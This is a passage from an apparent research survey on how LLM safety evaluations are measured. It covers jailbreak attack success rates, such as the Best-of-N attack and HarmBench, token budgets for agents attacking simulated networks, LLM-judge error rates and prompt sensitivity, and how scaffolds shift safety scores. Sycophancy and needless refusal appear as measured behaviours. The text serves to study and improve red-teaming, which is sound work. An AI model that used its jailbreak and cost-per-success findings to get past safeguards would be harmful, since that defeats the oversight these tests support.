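For attack algorithms, they ran one automated attack on 100 HarmBench prompts. Correcting how the software handled a single whitespace token raised the success rate against Llama 2 from 63% to 91%, a gap of 28 points. Against Llama 3.1 8B, five setups that a careful researcher might use gave rates between 71% and 85%, a spread of 14 points, and leaving out the system prompt gave 47%. If each rate came from a separate sample of 100 prompts, the 95% interval for either the 28-point gap or the 14-point spread would extend about 11 points each way. The whitespace effect is well outside that margin. The 14-point spread is less certain because it compares the highest and lowest of five results, although using the same prompts throughout makes the comparison more precise.

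Two widely used judges scored about 5.3 million responses from 25 models under ten attacks. The resulting attack success rates differed between the judges by up to 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models, so the choice of judge can favour one model over another.

They argue against greedy decoding by citing Hughes and colleagues, who found that sampling more responses to an unchanged prompt raised the success rate, but their own experiments all used greedy decoding. They also argue that researchers should compare attacks at equal budgets or equal success rates, and that English-only, single-message datasets are unrealistic. They describe the advantages of small datasets, which let researchers with little money test ideas quickly and can still reveal large effects.

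### Response length

HarmBench's 512-token limit keeps results from different attacks comparable. The shift of up to 30% described earlier supports having a limit, but it was measured with text matching, which typically counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a stock refusal phrase. Longer responses are more likely to contain such a phrase, which would lower the measured success rate. With a judge that checks for harmful content, longer responses should raise the rate, because they are more likely to include some. The 30% figure is a good reason to hold length constant, but it does not show how much length matters under HarmBench's own judge, or that 512 is the right limit.

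Beyer and colleagues found no common standard for token limits in later work. Some papers fix the number of tokens the target model writes, and others fix the number the judge reads. Beyer and colleagues prefer to let the model finish, as it would in a chat product. A fixed limit may also treat models unequally, since a model that reasons at length can use up a 512-token limit before it starts to answer.

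### Token budgets for agents

An agent working on a long task can use millions of tokens, and the cap on that number can determine whether it finishes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, given up to 100 million tokens per attempt, completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the next-highest average, at 16 steps.

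According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a 10-million-token cap would have reported that none could complete it. The success rate is also uncertain, since 3 successes in 10 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

AISI also has a suite of shorter cyber tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks tested from this suite were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

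Many short attempts cannot always replace a long one. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens needed for success varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale between attempts at the same task. If a task takes around 5 million tokens, nearly all of a hundred attempts limited to 1 million tokens each will fail. In the formula for repeated attempts, p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is close to zero below the necessary budget, so raising k, the number of attempts, hardly helps.

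McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared these uses of effort outside cybersecurity. They gave six models the same simple scaffold and ran every task ten times, five with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five without. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and any correct one counted. The five benchmarks were FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and HealthBench (medical advice). The table gives average gains in percentage points.

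| Benchmark | Usual and tested token limits | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from splitting the budget over ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M, 10M | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000, 5M | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3M, 10M | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M, 30M | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 16,000, 10M | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

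The gains from a higher token limit depend on the starting point. AISI's summary reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 to 10 million tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues start from the largest budgets in common use and find almost no further gain. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, so each problem accounts for 8.3 percentage points.

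Resubmission raised scores on every benchmark, partly because any correct answer counted. In the runs without feedback, scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not. Such feedback is realistic for someone breaking into a network, who can see whether the attack worked, but less realistic for an open-ended question whose answer can't be checked.

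Token limits also affect comparisons between models, because newer models tend to gain more from a larger budget. AISI measures this with an 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. On the cyber suite, the most capable models have a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizon is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap to track progress, because without it models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. The cap keeps the estimates comparable but understates what each model can do.

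### Memory, time limits and hardware

Agents write and run programs, so their results also depend on the computer they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tests this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends how much memory and processing power each task should have. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same software under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the most generous had no limit.

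| Resource limit | Tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, so the score barely changed. Beyond that, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can account for less than half of the gain. The rest came from agents using methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing a large set of standard packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the calculation from scratch.

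The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software repair problems. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, over 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but did not measure the size of the change. It advises distrusting leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. Evaluators who test agents for dangerous capabilities often use the same kind of environment as these coding tests.

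Infrastructure problems can also leave tasks out of the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure difficulties. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score 66.8% if the 23 missing problems counted as failures.

### Different outputs at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often gives different responses to the same prompt, although in theory the response should always be the same. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different responses. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations. When the lab used software that removes this dependence, all 1,000 responses were identical.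 Settings that enforce identical outputs slow a server by roughly a third, and hosted models currently come with no guarantee of identical outputs.

A tiny numerical change matters most when the next token is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several processor types and batch sizes, and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline refusals may therefore change with the hardware or batch size, though firm ones should not. In Larsen's refusal tests, 7.8% of labels changed between runs at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1, though the judge may have caused some of the changes.

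Agents take many steps, so one changed token can lead to a different series of actions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models with two scaffolds. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. Its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, single-run scores for two equally good systems would often differ by 2 or 3 points, and 95% of the differences would be less than about 4.2 points.

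Greedy decoding also limits what repetition can achieve. Suppose that across a set of true-or-false questions, a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, with k responses per question, the variance of a question's average score is

1/12 + 1/(6k)

where 1/12 comes from differences among questions and 1/(6k) from sampling. The variance is 0.25 with one response and 0.10 with ten. Greedy decoding turns every chance above one half into a certain success and every chance below it into a certain failure. The variance is then 0.25 however often the evaluator repeats the question. The statistician Evan Miller, whose argument *GYROval* summarises, warns against temperature 0 partly for this reason.

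Repeating a test on one day also cannot reveal later changes to a hosted model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies change their systems without announcing it, and recommends recording the settings and keeping the raw outputs.

### How much effort to allow

Batching and busy servers add noise, which an evaluator can reduce by averaging over runs on different days. But crashes from a tight memory limit only lower the score, so averaging more runs does not remove this error. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of memory and stopping it only at a higher limit, with the two levels close enough that scores at each agree within noise.

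The number of attempts and the token budget change what a test measures. A 2% chance of harm in one attempt and an 86.7% chance in a hundred are both correct, but their average describes no particular user. The evaluator therefore has to decide whose behaviour the test represents. McFadyen and colleagues suggest looking at both ends of the range, since small budgets show what a casual user could easily do and large ones show what a well-funded group could do.

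Large token budgets can be inexpensive for an attacker. AISI paid about $10 per run on average with a budget of 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If two of ten $10 attempts succeed, the cost per success is $50. As the token budget rises, this cost usually falls at first because more attempts succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is an estimate of what a cost-conscious attacker would spend.

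METR (2026) considers a score at any fixed budget unsatisfactory if scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, and suggests reporting how much each increase in spending adds to the score. A budget that matches a realistic user can also go out of date, because falling token prices let the same person buy more and longer attempts.

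## The model that judges the responses

An evaluator who uses a judge to label responses chooses a rubric, a judge prompt, a judge model and a rule for extracting the verdict from the model's reply. The *rubric* defines what counts as harmful. The *judge prompt* contains the rubric, the request, the response and instructions for reaching a verdict. A keyword search can replace the judge, but this substitution can reverse a finding.

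Two rubrics for the same benchmark can differ on what counts as harmful. A broken keylogger is harmful under HarmBench's own criteria. Zhang, who also used HarmBench requests, told the judge to look for specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, which a broken keylogger arguably doesn't provide. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) argues that judge models have rigid priors about what is unsafe, so rewriting a rubric may change the verdicts less than the evaluator intends.

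Evaluators often drop verdicts that their software cannot read, which is harmless only if the failures are unrelated to the content. In Zhang's study, 4.6% of verdicts were unreadable, with similar rates for every prompt. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, lost 30 of 210 responses, and all 30 came from three of the 15 questions. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tests for unreadable verdicts first, at a temperature of 0.5 so that the format varies. Only judges that pass are then tested for correctness, and after that for consistency across prompts.

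### How judge errors change a score

A judge can flag a harmless response (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). If p is the true share of harmful responses, FPR is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags, and FNR is the share of harmful responses that it misses, the measured share is

q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 responses are harmful, and the judge has an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 5%. It flags 80 of the harmful responses and 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 12.5% instead of the true 10%. False positives matter most when harm is rare. If the true rate were 1%, the measured rate would be about 5.8% with the same judge.

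If the judge has the same error rates on two target models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − FNR − FPR, here 0.75, and their order stays the same. If the error rates differ, the order can reverse. Suppose a second model gives harmful responses 14% of the time, but in a style that leads the judge to miss 45% of them. Out of 1,000 responses, the judge flags 77 harmful ones and 43 harmless ones, for a measured rate of 12.0%, and the more harmful model looks slightly safer.

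An evaluator who knows the error rates can solve the formula for p:

p = (q − FPR)/(1 − FNR − FPR)

For the first model this gives (0.125 − 0.05)/0.75 = 10%, as it should. Applying the first model's error rates to the second model would give 9.3% instead of 14%. The correction therefore needs error rates measured on responses from the same model, or at least on responses of the same kind.

### Response style

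Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured these error rates for four open judges in *Know Thy Judge*. They used 100 responses, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. Another model rewrote each response as bullet points, as a news report or as a story. New human labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting rarely changed whether a response was harmful.

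The table compares the original responses with the story versions. The last column applies the formula above to an imaginary model that gives harmful responses 20% of the time.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Measured rate if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12%, then 36% | 22%, then 14% | 35%, then 24% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50%, then 70% | 10%, then 4% | 18%, then 9% |
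| Llama Guard 3 | 4%, then 2% | 12%, then 18% | 29%, then 34% |
| WildGuard | 2%, then 12% | 12%, then 6% | 29%, then 22% |

Three of the four judges would rate a model as safer if it wrote its harmful responses as stories. On the original responses, ShieldGemma's estimate of the harmful rate is the closest to the true 20%, even though it misses half of the harmful responses, because it wrongly flags about as many safe ones. A plausible overall rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

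Each error rate comes from 50 responses, so an FPR of 12% means 6 responses, and its 95% interval is about 6% to 24%. The story format made HarmBench's judge miss 12 more harmful responses, which is unlikely to be chance, but WildGuard missed only 5 more. The other styles had smaller effects. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges.

### Zhang's twelve judge prompts

Eiras and colleagues changed the responses, while Zhang changed only the judge's instructions. Each of the six target models answered all 400 HarmBench requests once at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six, judged every response under all 12 prompts.

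Half of the prompts told the judge to split a response into claims and assess each one, and half asked for a single overall verdict. Within each half, some prompts gave the judge an expert persona and others used neutral language. Each of the four combinations had three wordings meant to be equivalent. The table averages Zhang's published rates of harmful responses over the four combinations.

| Target model | First wording | Second wording | Third wording | Swing across all 12 prompts |
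|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.3% | 18.6% | 35.8% | 24.2 points |
| GLM-5 | 13.7% | 11.2% | 23.2% | 18.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 9.3% | 20.5% | 17.1 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 9.2% | 6.7% | 15.5% | 13.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.3% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 4.2 points |

The largest swing is for DeepSeek V3, whose rate ranges from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference with a 95% interval of 20.4 to 28.7 points. Zhang concludes that surface wording matters more than the judging procedure or the persona. Across wordings of each model's most variable combination, the rate swings by 10.8 points on average, while changing the procedure or the persona moves the average rate by only 2 or 3 points.

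That comparison makes wording look more important, because it compares a range between extremes with a difference between averages. When every effect is measured as a difference between averages, the third wording still stands out, with a rate of 17.0% over all six models compared with 9.7% for the other two wordings together. It is the strictest wording in all four combinations for every target model except MiniMax M2. Without it, the other two wordings differ by 2.6 points, less than the 3.8 points between judging claim by claim and judging overall. Much of the apparent sensitivity to surface wording is therefore a consistent difference between one set of prompts and the rest.

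The cause is unclear. Zhang points to phrases in the persona prompts, such as "seasoned content safety specialist", but the neutral prompts have no persona and show the same shift. The appendix prints only the system prompts, and among those the third versions share no obvious feature that the first versions lack. The messages that present the request and the response may differ consistently. If so, averaging over the wordings would mix two standards of harm, and an evaluator would do better to find the difference and choose the intended standard.

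### The part played by copyright

The sensitivity is also concentrated in copyright requests, which make up 100 of the 400 items. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts. The next-largest swing was 5.4 points, for misinformation, and the rate for harassment did not change. If each category's swing is multiplied by its number of items, copyright accounts for about 79% of the total. From these figures, the swing for the other 300 requests taken together can be at most 3.5 points.

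These shares are approximate. Zhang's category averages, weighted by number of items, imply an overall harmful rate of 9.4%, but the rates for individual prompts average 12.2%, so the two tables may not use exactly the same data. The discrepancy is probably too small to overturn the result for copyright, whose swing is seven times the next largest.

Zhang attributes the copyright result to disagreement over how to interpret responses such as a paraphrase of a protected text. The rubric may also contribute, because song lyrics or a page of a novel are not "actionable information" in any ordinary sense. That leaves the judge without a clear rule to apply, so small changes of wording could change its verdict. Mazeika and colleagues avoided this problem in HarmBench by using a hashing method, instead of a judge model, to check copyright responses against the protected text. Zhang's headline figure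 probably overstates how sensitive scores are for evaluators who do the same or leave copyright out.

### How stable the ranking was

The average Kendall's τ of 0.89 has a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.96. To find out which pairs were unstable, Zhang randomly resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two of the 12 prompts put a pair in opposite orders. The last column of the next table comes from the published rates for the original 400 requests.

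| Pair | Redraws with a reversal | Less safe model under the 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% | GLM-5 in 9, Sonnet in 2, one tie |
| Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 67.9% | Sonnet in 11, Kimi in 1 |
| GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 | 55.8% | Kimi in 11, one tie |
| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 | 51.5% | GPT-4.1 in 11, one tie |
| Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2 | 16.5% | Kimi in all 12 |
| GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 | 11.7% | Sonnet in all 12 |
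| GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | GLM-5 in all 12 |
| Each of the other eight pairs | 1.0% or less | same model in all 12 |

The percentages make the ranking look less stable than the counts do, because a redraw counts as a reversal if even one prompt orders two models differently from the rest. On the original requests, only three results differ from the majority. Sonnet looks less safe than GLM-5 under two prompts, by 0.2 and 1.8 points, and Kimi looks less safe than Sonnet under one, by 0.6 points. GLM-5's rate exceeds Sonnet's by as much as 7.2 points under other prompts. Two evaluators who each picked one of these prompts at random would usually agree on which of two models is safer, but could report very different rates.

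Sonnet's position needs some caution because it judged its own responses, and Zhu lists a preference for a model's own output among the documented faults of judges. In Zhang's smaller comparison of judge models, GLM-5 handled all the prompts with the third wording and found more harm (14.2%) than Sonnet (7.9%) or MiniMax M2 (8.6%) did with the other wordings. But Sonnet found 17.0% with the third wording in the main experiment, so this result doesn't show that GLM-5 is the strictest judge. The smaller comparison changes the judge and the wording together, as Zhang acknowledges, so it can't measure the effect of either alone.

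### Why Messing found so little effect of wording

Wording contributed less than 5% of the variance in a single AILuminate label, so Messing concluded that prompt engineering was not the bottleneck. Zhang's swings of up to 24 points are compatible with that figure because they are swings in rates averaged over many labels. DeepSeek's 12 rates have a standard deviation of 8.4 points, or a variance of 0.0071. A single yes-or-no label with DeepSeek's average rate of 26.2% has a variance of 0.262 × 0.738 = 0.194. The average effect of the prompt is therefore only 3.7% of the variance in one label, even for the model with the largest swing, and about 1.6% for the six models pooled. As in Messing's MMLU figures, averaging over many items shrinks the other variance but not the effect of the prompt.

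Wording also had almost no effect on Messing's overall average, so the choice of measure does not explain everything. One reason is that Messing's three judges reacted differently to the wordings, so their reactions could offset one another. Zhang's main experiment has only one judge, so no such offsetting is possible.

The responses differed too. People or models can disagree only about borderline cases, and judges labelled 94% of the AILuminate responses safe, mostly unanimously. Each hazard category supplied a twelfth of the AILuminate prompts, so no category could dominate as copyright does in HarmBench. Residual variance also differed greatly between categories in Messing's data: it was 0.001 for specialised advice and 0.033 for sex crimes.

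The result also depends on how much the wordings differ. Zhang's prompts include two procedures for reaching a verdict. Messing calls the estimate for wording a lower bound and warns that the variance shares do not apply to benchmarks with different rates of harm. The two studies suggest that wording matters little when several judges label mostly clear-cut responses, but can matter a great deal when one judge labels many borderline ones.

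### Repeating the same judgment

Zhang ran the judge once for each combination of response and prompt at temperature 0, so the study can't separate the effect of a prompt from the judge's own inconsistency. Target models are not fully repeatable even at temperature 0. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) tested whether judges are, using aisev, the open-source evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. Aisev did not set a temperature for its judge, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about half the time.

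Tamba then made 690 calls to models from two providers under several sampling settings. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the changes, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed under forced greedy decoding. Users can no longer set the temperature on some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

The seven items were borderline, so the result does not mean that a fifth of all verdicts are unstable. If 6% of a benchmark's responses were borderline and two in seven of those could change, about 1.7% of its labels would be affected, and changes in opposite directions would partly cancel in the average. That is small compared with a 24-point swing, but large enough to produce a 0.6-point reversal like the one between Kimi and Sonnet. An unstable verdict also matters when it alone decides whether a system passes.

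In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked judges which of two responses was safer and also saw votes change between runs at temperature 0. They suggest that a changed vote is a sign that the judge finds the two responses almost equally safe, and they recommend repeating such runs and averaging the results.

Graded scores can be noisy without disrupting a ranking. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The typical standard deviation of a response's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the correlation between the average scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. The ranking was easy to preserve, though, because the responses came from three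 widely separated levels of sycophancy.

### Human labels on attacked models

Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) to check judges against people. They sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, with and without attacks designed to defeat their safeguards, and kept the responses that one judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People then rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

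Only 1,437 of the flagged responses, or 22%, were harmful by this standard. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of the responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain requests and on 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges do little better than chance in tests with attacks.

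The selection of responses limits that conclusion. The StrongREJECT judge had flagged every response in the set as harmful, correctly or not, so the set contains few of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. If an attack produced 900 obvious refusals and 100 responses that the first judge flagged, a second judge that was right about all the refusals and half of the flagged responses would be 95% accurate overall. The shortage of plain refusals probably explains much of the gap between these results and those of Eiras and colleagues, who measured accuracies of 70% to 93%. The selection also penalises judges that resemble the first one. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would call every response in the set harmful and score exactly 50%.

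However, similar thresholds can't be the whole explanation. For one judge, JailJudge, Schwinn and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, that chance ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack, so no threshold would have separated the two groups well.

Flagged responses also determine an attack's reported success. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and selects the response that a judge rates most harmful, which gives the judge thousands of chances to produce a false positive. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction and the lowest after.

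The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, precision is 80/125 = 64%, and the corrected rate is 12.5% × 0.64 = 8%. This is below the true rate of 10% because it leaves out the 20 harmful responses that the judge missed. Estimating how many it missed would require labelling unflagged responses, and in the example a random sample of 100 of these would contain only about two harmful ones. Schwinn and colleagues for this reason labelled only flagged responses, so their corrected rates are better read as lower bounds.

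They also recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request before counting the attack as a success. If each flagged response had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, ten would include at least one harmful response about 91% of the time. Flagged responses to the same request are probably similar, so the real figure would be lower.

Another remedy is to keep only requests that judges handle well. Selecting the 41 easiest of the 100 raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%, but it also changes what the benchmark covers. A model could then do badly on subtle harms, such as propaganda, without affecting its score.

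### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators often report how well two judges agree instead. In Larsen's study of refusals, two judges agreed on 89% of labels. Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Larsen's κ was 0.62, which implies that the judges would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance, because both used the same label most of the time. Even κ = 1 would not show that the judges were accurate, because two copies of the same judge at temperature 0 would agree almost perfectly and make nearly all the same mistakes.

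Schwinn and colleagues found that different judges also make the same mistakes. On responses that all the other judges had labelled wrongly, one judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% and another's from 54% to 17%. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. For several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently contradicted the human labels.

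Statistics borrowed from educational testing can mislead in a similar way. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists and computed KR-20, a standard measure of whether the items on a test rank people consistently. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for a perfect answer key. It mainly reflected the checklists and the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

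This is the basis of a disagreement with Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They test judges in two stages. The first adds typing errors, line breaks and synonyms to the judge prompt and checks that the ratings remain consistent. Only judges that pass go on to a comparison with human ratings. One of the first-stage measures is

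reliability = variance in estimated quality/(variance in estimated quality + error variance)

Choi and colleagues require a value above 0.7 and treat a lower one as a sign that the model is unfit to judge. Zhu objects that the value also depends on the responses. If the error variance is 1, the value is 0.8 for responses with a quality variance of 4 but 0.5 for more uniform responses with a variance of 1, even though the judge is the same. A good judge could therefore fail the test on a safety benchmark where almost every response is a refusal.

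The objection applies to the threshold, and varying the prompt is still useful. Choi and colleagues also consider a prompt with a different structure to be a new measuring instrument that needs its own test, rather than a variation. By that standard, Zhang's claim-by-claim and overall prompts are two instruments, and comparing wordings within each is the better way to measure instability.

Zhu recommends reporting both of a judge's error rates against known answers. The judge in that study credited 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so too many answers would reach a pass mark based on its scores. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of its 85 errors, and those are the lines to rewrite first.

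## Answer formats and agent scaffolds

Benchmarks score a system's final output with a judge or an answer key. Inside a scaffold, that output can come from several calls to the target model, some of which may leave out part of the question. Developers mostly report safety scores from direct calls, even for models that customers will run inside scaffolds.

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras, tests whether scores from direct calls carry over to scaffolds. In the version revised in October 2026, six models answer the same items in four ways.

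| Set-up | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct call | The model receives the item once and answers it. |
| ReAct | The model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds. |
| Critic | The model answers, a second copy checks the answer for harm, bias, sycophancy and factual errors, and the first copy may revise it once. |
| Map-reduce | One call splits the task into sub-questions, separate worker calls answer one each, and a final call combines their answers. |

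ReAct was a mild change in this experiment. Its only tools were a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the prompt, and the models used any of them in only about a quarter of the logged runs. If a model doesn't make a tool call, the scaffold doesn't call it again. The results may not apply to agents with web access.

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The items were 817 questions from TruthfulQA, 800 from BBQ, 500 opinion questions that test sycophancy by having the user press the model to agree, and 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, which test for needless refusal. A response counts as "safe" if it is correct on TruthfulQA or BBQ, doesn't go along with the user on the opinion questions, or correctly answers or refuses on XSTest and OR-Bench. The safety score therefore partly measures ordinary accuracy. The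 full grid has 6 × 4 × 2,617 = 62,808 responses, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. Most of the excluded responses were 2,000 sycophancy responses from the wrong version of Gemini.

Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, and lists the departures from the plan. The original "sycophancy" items tested facts about AI, so Gringras replaced them and kept the originals as a control. A configuration error limited every call to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 for scaffolds. On XSTest and OR-Bench, 42% of Gemini's logged responses ended with a call of at least 1,000 tokens, so truncation may have affected some of those results.

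### The equivalence margin and what pooling cancels

Finding no significant difference between two set-ups is weak evidence that they are the same, because a small test can miss a real difference. In an *equivalence test*, the evaluator fixes a margin in advance, here two points either way, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. The interval runs from −1.19 to −0.30 points for ReAct and from −1.37 to −0.28 for the critic. Both pass the test, although both differences are also significantly different from zero.

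Map-reduce fails by a wide margin, lowering the pooled rate of safe responses from 75.9% to 68.6%. This drop of 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1) is about one extra unsafe response for every 14 items.

The next table shows these effects in points for each benchmark. The benchmark rows include only items with a result under both the scaffold and the direct call, while the last row includes all responses.

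| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The critic passes the pooled test because a loss on BBQ and a gain on TruthfulQA nearly cancel. Only four of the twelve benchmark results are equivalent to a direct call: ReAct on the first three benchmarks and the critic on the last. The pooled figures also depend on how many items each benchmark has. If all four benchmarks were weighted equally, the effects would be about −1.1 for ReAct, −0.5 for the critic and −5.2 for map-reduce.

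The critic's loss on BBQ comes from questions whose passage gives the answer. Accuracy on these fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while on ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct, it rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. A likely reason is that a reviewer told to look for bias pushes the model towards "unknown" even when the passage gives the answer. BBQ counts this as a failure, although it reflects too much caution rather than prejudice.

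The gain from map-reduce on XSTest and OR-Bench is also ambiguous. Safe prompts make up 375 of the 500 items, so a model that refuses both safe and unsafe prompts less often will usually score higher. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's needless refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Gringras logged the text of 150 map-reduce runs, about half of them on multiple-choice items. Option markers such as "(A)" appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting call and in the same number of final calls, but in only 8 of the 423 worker calls. Workers on multiple-choice items were therefore almost always answering open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to the options. On an ambiguous BBQ item, for example, the worker's input would not show that "cannot be determined" was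 a permitted answer. DeepSeek's rate of biased answers on such items rose from 2.7% with a direct call to 28.9% with map-reduce.

A variant of map-reduce added the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ items in each set-up. Recovery is the share of the loss that the variant restored:

recovery = (variant − map-reduce)/(direct − map-reduce)

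| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | With options restored | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
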